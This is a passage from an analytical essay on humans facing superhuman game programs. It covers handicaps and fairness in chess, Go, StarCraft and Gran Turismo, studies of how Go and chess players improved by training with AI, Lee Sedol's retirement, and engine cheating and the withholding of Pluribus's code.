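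GT Sophy also raced under unequal conditions. It responded in about 25 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for a professional athlete, and it detected cars behind it as clearly as those in front. But human drivers could change gear manually and adjust their steering 60 times a second, compared with the program's 10. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and every version still lapped one of the tracks faster than any person. This is good evidence that reaction time didn't explain its speed when driving alone. They did not repeat the test in traffic, where reacting quickly to another car may matter more.

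Fairness also depends on what each side knows about the other. Before the 1997 match, Deep Blue's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, but Kasparov could not see the computer's recent games. When Kramnik played an earlier version of Deep Fritz in 2002, the programmers stopped changing it well before the match and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. That match ended 4–4. The different conditions can't fully explain why Kramnik did better than Kasparov, since he also faced a different program and computer.

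Most players consented to meeting AlphaStar in ranked games in 2019, but it played under an anonymous account, so they didn't know which games were against it. Vinyals and colleagues wanted to measure its strength before people adapted to it. They note that the games therefore don't show how well it would do against opponents who played it repeatedly. The anonymity was useful to DeepMind, but it kept players from looking for the program's weaknesses, as they could with an ordinary rival.

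### Giving the person a chance

Fair conditions don't help a much weaker player. The 2006 match was the last major chess match between a person and a computer on even terms. Organisers who still wanted a contest turned to odds games, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. The table shows how two strong grandmasters did against leading engines.

| Engine | Engine's handicap | Person | Person's result |
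|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka, 2008 | None | Vadim Milov | Lost ½–1½ |
| Rybka, 2008 | One pawn and the first move | Vadim Milov | Won 1½–½ |
| Rybka, 2008 | A rook for a knight or bishop | Vadim Milov | Won 2½–1½ |
| Komodo, 2020 | A knight | David Smerdon | Won 5–1 |

Milov, then 28th in the world, lost narrowly without a handicap and won narrowly with handicaps, though over very few games. Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 with a knight handicap, which was evidently more than he needed. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 280 points. Most commentators had expected Komodo to win, which shows how hard it is to guess the right handicap in advance.

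An ordinary engine isn't built for these games. Like a Go program in a handicap game, it rates most of its moves as about equally bad, so its ratings don't steer it toward the complicated positions where a person is likely to make a mistake.

Developers have therefore trained versions of Leela especially for starting without a knight or a queen. Players describe the knight version as an even match for grandmasters. Reports of the queen version's playing strength range from about 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. Presumably the low figure applies to slow games, where a person has time to make the extra queen count. If so, a player rated 2400 would have an expected score of

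1 / (1 + 10^((2700 − 2400)/400)) = 0.15

in the fastest games and 0.91 in the slowest. The clock would then let players adjust the difficulty much more finely than adding or removing pieces. These are informal reports rather than results of a controlled match, but they suggest that training for the handicap makes a large difference, since a queen is worth about three knights.

Another option is to weaken the engine, which gives the person a normal starting position. But a weakened Stockfish doesn't play like a weaker person, so Maia is a more natural opponent.

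An even score doesn't guarantee a real contest. If an engine plays at full strength in half its games and deliberately loses the rest, the person scores 50%, but no game is ever in doubt. In a well-chosen odds game, the person also scores 50% on average, but either side could win. Suits would call the engine that throws games a trifler. A striving player who found out would have good reason to feel cheated of a struggle, even after winning. When the engine starts without its queen, the person can see the handicap and the engine still plays at full strength, as KataGo did in Shin Jin-seo's two-stone match.

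Sony used handicaps when it released GT Sophy to the public in 2023. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023) describes a one-month trial in the game Gran Turismo 7, in which each player raced against four copies of the program and chose a beginner, intermediate or expert level. The player had the faster car, except in a one-on-one mode where the cars were equal.

The program became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars and nine tracks. From March 2025, players could choose and tune its cars and set how quickly it used up tyres and fuel. Sony AI (2025) says the original aim was to beat the world's best players and the next challenge is to make races enjoyable for people at every level. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the latest version, released in December 2025, comes only with a $29.99 add-on. That gives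 the company a new, commercial reason to care whether people like racing against the program.

### Whether people enjoy it

Few controlled studies have measured how much people enjoy playing against a superhuman opponent. Sony AI says GT Sophy's releases received strong support from players, but its announcement includes no ratings or comparison with the game's older computer drivers.

Some of the experts who faced the program in 2021 spoke warmly of it. Takuma Miyazono, who raced against it, felt "a kind of friendly rivalry". Emily Jones, who tried to beat its lap times, picked up new ideas about where to brake. Valerio Gallo saw the program's route round one track and later cut almost 0.3 seconds from his own time there, enough to beat the lap that had defeated him. These are encouraging signs that people can benefit from losing to a strong opponent. But Wurman and colleagues chose which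 comments to publish, and collected them after the July event, where Miyazono's team had won. Gallo might also have improved with practice anyway.

In a convincing experiment, researchers would randomly assign ordinary players to a full-strength program, a handicapped one or a weakened one, ask them how much they enjoyed each game, and record whether they chose to play again. The experiment would need to run for several weeks because the novelty of facing a famous program may wear off.

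The study closest to this topic is *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), which examines whether people should know that their opponent is superhuman. Its headline figures show that telling simulated players greatly increased their trust in a StarCraft II opponent and made it seem fairer. The researchers simulated these players by having Google's Gemini language model answer as invented characters, such as a novice who builds up an economy and avoids early attacks. A separate experiment with 32 real people produced quite different results.

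The table compares ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. "Trust" included willingness to play another match, so it is the study's closest measure of enjoyment.

| Players | Fairness, not told | Fairness, told | Trust, not told | Trust, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real novices | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Real intermediates | 4.25 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Real experts | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.60 |
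| Simulated novices and intermediates | 1.85 | 3.65 | 2.45 | 4.50 |
| Simulated experts | 1.55 | 3.45 | 1.70 | 4.35 |

The simulated players found the opponent fairer when they knew it was superhuman, while real people at every level found it less fair. Trust changed in the same direction for real novices and experts as for the simulated players, but in the opposite direction for intermediates. Language models' guesses about how people would react are therefore a poor substitute for asking people, at least about fairness.

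The human results are weak evidence too. The study divided its 32 participants by three levels of skill and three kinds of opponent, so each group had fewer than four people on average. One or two unusual answers could produce differences of this size.

The simulated comparison has further problems. Chua and colleagues describe the opponent behind the "not told" ratings inconsistently, in one place as apparently of human strength and in another as superhuman but hiding its ability. The difference in ratings may therefore come from the opponent's strength as well as from what the players knew. The opponent also sent chat messages, including one that announced a 90% probability of the player's defeat, and it mentioned its superior abilities only in games where players had been told about them, so some of the ratings may be reactions to boasting.

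Chua and colleagues also report that some players who learned that their opponent was superhuman stopped trying to win and set themselves smaller goals, such as surviving as long as possible. The researchers regard this as a harmful effect of disclosure. It may be harmful for an achievement player if the program was beatable. But a striving player facing certain defeat might be sensible to choose a smaller goal, because lasting ten minutes can still be a real struggle.

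Even if larger studies confirmed that people rate a hidden superhuman opponent as fairer, this would be a bad argument for hiding it. People can't object to an advantage they don't know about, and the same reasoning would excuse someone who secretly used an engine in an online game. Asking players beforehand, as DeepMind did, at least lets those who want a human opponent refuse. A website could also reveal the program's identity after each game so that players could decide whether to face it again.

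## Effects on human skill, style and careers

Few Go professionals have played a public match against a superhuman program, but nearly all now study with one. The effects are hard to measure because there is no comparable group of professionals who haven't used these programs. Researchers have had to compare players before and after the programs became available, or players in countries that gained access at different times.

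### Better moves after AlphaGo

The European champion Fan Hui lost five private games to AlphaGo some months before Lee Sedol's match. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, Fan said the games made him see Go completely differently, and his world ranking then rose sharply. This is only one player, and his rise could have had other causes.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, looked for the same effect across a profession. They collected about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played against other people between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they had a Go program choose its own move in the same position, then estimate the player's chance of winning after either one. They call the difference the human–AI gap:

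gap = V(program's move) − V(player's move)

If the player would have a 56% chance of winning after the program's move and has a 53% chance after the move played, the gap is 3 percentage points. The gap is zero when the player chooses the program's move. Over the whole period, the average gap was 3.49 points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounted for much of the average.

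Shin, Kim and Kim found a meaningful improvement in professionals' play only after strong open-source programs such as Leela Zero came out in October 2017, 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016. Until then, professionals could study the moves AlphaGo had played but couldn't get its evaluation of any others. With the open-source programs, they could enter any position and see the estimated winning chance for each candidate move, along with the expected continuation. Shin and his colleagues concluded that players learn from seeing a program's reasoning and not just its actions.

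The open-source programs displayed percentages and variations, so calling their output "reasoning" is an overstatement. They also gave players far more material, since a professional could check hundreds of positions in a day instead of going over a few dozen AlphaGo games. Alternatively, players may have needed more than 19 months to learn from AlphaGo's games. The study can't separate these explanations.

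A later, larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), analysed 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. It compared each move with the one KataGo rated best, using 10,000 simulations per decision, or 58 billion in all. The study's index of decision quality rises as the gap between the two moves shrinks. The index stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories of 2016 and 2017.

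The researchers also recorded the first novel move in each game, meaning the first to produce a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. The earlier this move came, the higher the game's novelty score. After 2017, novel moves came earlier, mostly by move 35. Novel moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo and better afterwards.

A move can count as novel in this sense even if the player didn't think of it. For centuries, professionals believed that invading a corner early in the game gave up more than it gained, but programs do it often. The first professional to copy such an invasion in a given position would have been credited with a novel move, even if KataGo had suggested it. We would expect novel moves to become more common for a while as players try out what the programs play, whether or not the players have become more inventive.

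The earlier study's average gap roughly limits how large the improvement could be. A professional who matched the program on every move would gain only about 3.5 percentage points per move, so the actual improvement must be smaller. The average professional move improved, but the graph of the results doesn't show who improved most, because its band shows the uncertainty around the average, not the spread between players. The graph has misled readers, including the essayist Karlsson, who first wrote that within a few years the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players of the years before AI. He later corrected the claim.

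The level of play barely moved for 66 years and then climbed just as the programs arrived, which is strong evidence that they contributed to the rise, even without a control group. Many tournaments moved online in 2020, and secret use of AI may have inflated the figures for the last two years. But Shin, Kim and Kim had already found the improvement in games played up to March 2020.

Professionals as a group also didn't win more games by playing better moves, because every game still has a loser. Those who learned fastest from the programs overtook slower learners in the rankings.

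### Whether players understand the moves they copy

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, interprets the same research differently. The blogger, a competitive Go player who practises with AI, thinks it has had a minimal effect on human performance. Nearly all the improvement comes before about move 60, where players can replay memorised variations and make few decisions of their own. The blogger finds no improvement after that. The Korean games in the 2020 study lasted 216 moves on average, so the part without improvement makes up more than two-thirds of a typical game and includes most of the fighting.

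The larger study can't answer the objection directly, since it examined only the first 60 moves of each game. Its researchers tested for memorisation and concluded that it could not fully explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the novelty. According to Karlsson, about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program, which leaves about 60% for moves that differed from the program's choice. TuesdayBornWhale finds such rebuttals unconvincing. A move can differ from KataGo's first choice and still come from memory, for example if it was KataGo's second choice or another program's first.

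Players may learn most from programs in the opening. Early positions recur, and an idea such as the early corner invasion carries over from one game to the next. By the middle of the game almost every position is new, and a program's advantage comes largely from searching thousands of continuations, which a student can't copy. Players might therefore understand the new openings quite well and still play the middle game no better than before.

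Measuring mistakes by the chance of winning could also hide some improvement. By SAI's formula, with the confidence setting β at 0.2, a 2-point mistake lowers the player's chance of winning from 50% to 40% in an even game, but only from 95% to 93% when the player leads by 15 points. If both players now know the opening well, more games may still be close at move 60, and the same quality of play after that would produce a larger gap than it used to. Researchers could check for this by measuring mistakes in points instead.

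The opposite error is also possible, because KataGo's estimates are based on strong play after the move. A professional who copies a difficult move gets full credit for it in the index, even without knowing how to follow it up. The moves after 60 are the best place to see whether the player deserved that credit, so I find the critic's observation hard to dismiss.

After losing the first game of the July 2026 match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo said he had not expected the program's third move at all and felt that everything he had prepared was gone within two moves, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Shin won the next two games, so the world's top player evidently relies on more than memorised openings. A proper test would put professionals in strange positions that nobody has studied, and compare those who trained with a program with those who spent the same hours on human games.

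### Training with chess computers

Chess computers became widely available in Western Europe from 1977, but for political reasons players in the Soviet Union could hardly get them until the late 1980s. This difference gave Gaessler and Piezunka something close to a control group for *Training with AI*, their study of more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games.

The logic of such a comparison is simple. Suppose that Western players had been improving by 10 rating points a year and then improved by 18 once they had computers, while Soviet players went from 12 to 14 over the same years without them. The estimated effect of the computers is (18 − 10) − (14 − 12), or 6 points a year. Subtracting the Soviet change removes anything that affected both groups, such as better chess books. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

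Gaessler and Piezunka found that access to chess computers sped up learning and gave players a competitive advantage. The computers substituted for human training partners, so they helped most where such partners were scarce. Weaker players gained more than stronger ones. A computer had to play better than its owner to be useful, because otherwise the owner could anticipate its moves. Early home machines were far from superhuman, so the best players had little to learn from them.

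The players who lost out were those without a computer who faced opponents with one and, to some extent, those who had benefited from living near a strong club. This is better evidence of cause than the Go studies provide, but it assumes that nothing else changed only in the West. Bobby Fischer's world championship in 1972 drew many people there into chess, and some of them would have improved quickly in the late 1970s anyway.

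However, players who trained with computers were worse at noticing and exploiting human mistakes, because computers don't make the same kinds of mistakes as people. Gaessler and Piezunka recommend combining computer training with human opponents. A program such as Maia, which imitates people's blunders, might provide this practice more cheaply, but the chess programs they studied were too early to test that.

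Later evidence on chess is less controlled. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes a study of 125 years of professional tournaments that measured how often players chose the same move as Stockfish. The share rose throughout the period, and rose faster among players born after about 1980, who could practise against strong programs when young. Because the share was already rising long before computers, other causes must also have contributed. Agreement with Stockfish also tends to overstate the skill of players who learned from engines.

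### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players can normally see which move a program prefers but have to guess the idea behind it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's network and teach them to four leading chess grandmasters.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network represents it internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers took pairs of continuations, one that the search preferred and one that it rejected, and looked for a set of weights v such that

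v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for every pair, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal numbers for the preferred and rejected lines. Among the possible solutions, they favoured those that used few of the numbers.

In a toy example, each line is represented by three numbers. In the first pair, the preferred line is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and the rejected one is (0.2, 0.6, 0.5). In the second pair, the preferred line is (0.7, 0.9, 0.1) and the rejected one is (0.4, 0.5, 0.3). Giving all the weight to the first number ranks both pairs correctly, by 0.8 to 0.2 and by 0.7 to 0.4. Giving it all to the second number ranks the first pair incorrectly. The first number therefore tracks some feature that separates the lines AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects in these pairs, although the feature does not yet have a name.

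Many sets of weights found this way would be useless to a student, so Schut and colleagues applied two further tests. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and dropped any concept it could not learn. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped concepts that human play already expressed well.

The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles built on the same concepts, and finally solved new puzzles. All four scored higher at the end than at the start, though some improved much more than others.

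If a second attempt were as likely to go worse as better, all four grandmasters would improve by luck one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. No comparison group solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from warming up or from guessing what sort of move the researchers were looking for. Answers counted as correct if they matched the move AlphaZero would play. That is a reasonable way to test whether AlphaZero's ideas can be taught, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters went on to win more games.

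Go players are still mostly guessing at why the programs play the moves they do. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that even the best players have not worked out the general principles behind the moves. Nicholas Tomlin, who studied the concepts inside AlphaGo Zero, thinks players have so far picked up only a small part of what they could learn.

### Style and access in professional Go

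Both comments come from Michelle Kim's February 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, whose text also appears in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. According to the report, Shin Jin-seo sits down with KataGo every morning and follows the blue spot that marks its suggested move. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that Shin chose the program's move 37.5% of the time, while the average for all players was 28.5%.

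In a game of 216 moves, where each side plays 108, Shin would match the program about 40 times and the average player about 31 times. Nine moves can easily decide a professional game. The figures don't show how much of this difference comes from studying with AI. A stronger player would agree with a strong program more often even without studying with one, and some moves are so obvious that everyone finds them. A comparison with the best players of 2015, measured by the same program, would be more informative.

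The change in style is easiest to see in the opening. Players used to show their personalities in the first 50 moves. Now many memorise the same efficient sequences, and the contest starts in the middle of the game. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in 2021 that seeing the same openings again and again was tiring and painful for both players and fans.

This complaint is compatible with the finding that professional moves became more novel. The novelty score compares a game with past games, so it can rise when players all abandon the old openings, even if they then play much like each other. Fans who enjoyed variety lost something, as did players such as Ke Jie who were good at inventing openings. Players who had been weak in the opening gained, because they could now learn good moves from a program.

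Women seem to have gained more than most players. For decades, the best training was to study and play with top men, whose circles women found hard to enter. Nam says that women can now get strong practice from a program instead. In 2022, Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. In 2024, Kim Chae-young won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League as the only woman taking part.

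By her own account, Kim Chae-young learned from the programs that much of the intuition she had built up since childhood was wrong, and she needed time to give it up. She also learned that the top men, who had once seemed invincible, made plenty of mistakes. Her account is good evidence of how one professional's confidence changed, but weaker evidence about women in general, because two successful players might have succeeded without the programs. A study could compare the ratings of men and women before and after 2017 and check whether the gap closed most for women who had lacked strong training partners.

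People still prefer to watch humans play. The commentator Park Jeong-sang says that games between programs are too complex for fans to follow and too free of mistakes to be exciting. Stafford points out that chess has become more popular since Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so human professionals have not lost their audience to engines.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee Sedol stopped playing professionally in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. In an interview with 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수[AI WORLD 2026]*, he laughingly called himself the first person to lose his job in the age of AI. He had wanted to advance Go technique and inspire people by showing them new paths. He felt he could no longer do this once players had to understand and follow AI, and his profession lost its meaning for him.

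Lee learned Go as an art, and he thinks art should have no correct answer. Players now study with what he calls an answer sheet. If he could go back to 2016, he would still accept the match because he considers it an honour to have been the first to play AlphaGo, but he regrets preparing so little.

Lee could have continued his career, because tournaments still paid people to play Go. He lost the part of the work he valued most. In Nguyen's terms, a striving player can still enjoy a close game with another person when a stronger program exists. But Lee wanted to discover things about Go that nobody knew, and a superhuman program interferes with that.

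Lee's testimony is the best evidence of his own motives, though people tend to simplify their reasons for such decisions as years pass. He was 36 when he retired, and younger rivals were overtaking him. His case is also weak evidence of how many other players felt the same. Shin Jin-seo, who faces stronger programs than Lee did, says that AI is a reason to keep improving.

By September 2026, Lee sounded more hopeful about the game. According to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*, he told a conference in Seoul that he and Shin were now as far apart as heaven and earth and that he would need a handicap to play Shin, a difference he attributed to progress in AI. He said that a player who understands three in ten of a program's moves can be among the top-ranked, and that after years of study professionals have begun to play a human kind of Go again.

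This partly contradicts the critics who think players only memorise. But it is an expert's impression, and Lee has not competed since 2019, so some of the gap between him and Shin must come from age and lack of practice.

He has since written books, designed board games and taught at a university in Ulsan, and says he is still looking for his main occupation. Most people who lose their work to a program don't have his fame to help them start again.

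### Using an engine in secret

The human–AI gap shrinks when a player learns from a program, but also when a player secretly copies its moves during a game. Shin, Kim and Kim applied this measure to a match between professionals in which one player had cheated, and it detected the cheating. Other evidence is therefore needed to tell whether a small gap comes from learning or cheating.

In an early case from European Go, the referee of an online team championship accused an Italian player in 2018 of using AI. The player's moves had closely matched those of the program Leela, and more closely online than in person. The organisers cancelled the player's results and banned the player. Critics objected that the analysis was careless and hard to check and that the evidence was circumstantial. The Italian team appealed, and the player was cleared.

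Even a good statistical test will flag many honest players if few players cheat. Suppose a test catches 90% of players who use an engine and wrongly flags 2% of those who don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 players.

| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 69% |

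Organisers who demand stronger evidence make fewer false accusations but miss more cheats. Chess websites use automatic detection and are willing to close accounts, including those of titled players. Go organisers have been more reluctant to act, partly because an accusation can draw them into a long public quarrel.

Secret AI use was common even where players had almost nothing to win. A teacher at an online Go school estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game of the school's practice league, which had no prizes or ratings, and that one in ten did so regularly. Some of the games were better than any the teachers could have played, so reviewing them was pointless.

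Students who later talked about consulting a program during games mostly cited curiosity and laziness. They would start a normal game, get stuck on an annoying move and glance at a program already running on a second screen. Others didn't want to look incompetent in front of the school. Some allowed themselves only moves that the program estimated would lose no more than a few points. Many felt they had remained in control and were using the program to express their own ideas.

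The teacher thinks these students were fooling themselves. A good move often looks obvious once a program has pointed it out, but recognising a good move is easier than finding one. A student who checks the answer during a game never learns whether they would have found it. Students can find out by playing the whole game alone and then comparing their worst moves with the program's suggestions.

This account of how cheating harms the cheat is plausible, but it comes from one teacher's observations, and the estimate that half the students cheated depends on the teacher's judgement of which games looked suspicious. Nobody measured how much those students improved compared with honest ones, so slow learners may also have been more tempted to cheat. The harm to opponents needs less proof, because they had agreed to play another student and unknowingly played a program.

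Cameras seemed to deter cheating better than warnings did. During the pandemic, players in important online tournaments had to film themselves, and cheating appeared to become rare, even though a determined cheat could have got round the camera. If most people cheat on impulse, a small obstacle may be enough to stop them. But the tournaments with cameras were also the most prestigious, and their players may have behaved differently for other reasons.

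### Keeping Pluribus's code private

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook presented Pluribus, the first program to beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. It learned its basic strategy by playing against itself for eight days, which cost about $144 in computing, and refined that strategy by searching during play. The developers did not release the code because they feared that people would use it to cheat in online games, where a player who secretly uses a program can take other people's money.

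Pluribus beat professional poker players by more than 0.03 big blinds per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes, so at a table where it is $1, Pluribus would win about 3 cents a hand. A copy playing 75 hands an hour at each of four tables would make about $9 an hour, or $216 if it ran all day, before the website's fee. Ordinary players would probably lose money faster than the professionals did and not know why.

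The professionals who played against the program knew they were playing a program. Jason Les felt hopeless against it, but Jimmy Chou seemed to learn something new for his own game each time he played. The developers kept the code private, which protected online players from one kind of cheating but also denied other professionals a program to train with, as Go players have in KataGo.

It is hard to say how much protection the decision gave. The developers published a description of the method, including outlines of the main algorithms, so that other researchers could check and build on it. A skilled programmer could have used these to write a similar program, and training it would have cost little. Programs for analysing poker hands were already on sale, and websites were already trying to keep bots out. Withholding the code probably stopped people who could have run a finished program but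 not written one, though there is no way to count the games they would have played.

KataGo and Leela Zero, by contrast, were released for free. Kim Chae-young trained with these programs, but students at the online Go school also used them on second screens to cheat. Strangers play poker for money, so a single dishonest user can do immediate financial harm to many people. Go players who study with a free program have more to gain from its release, and a cheated opponent in an unrated game usually loses only time.
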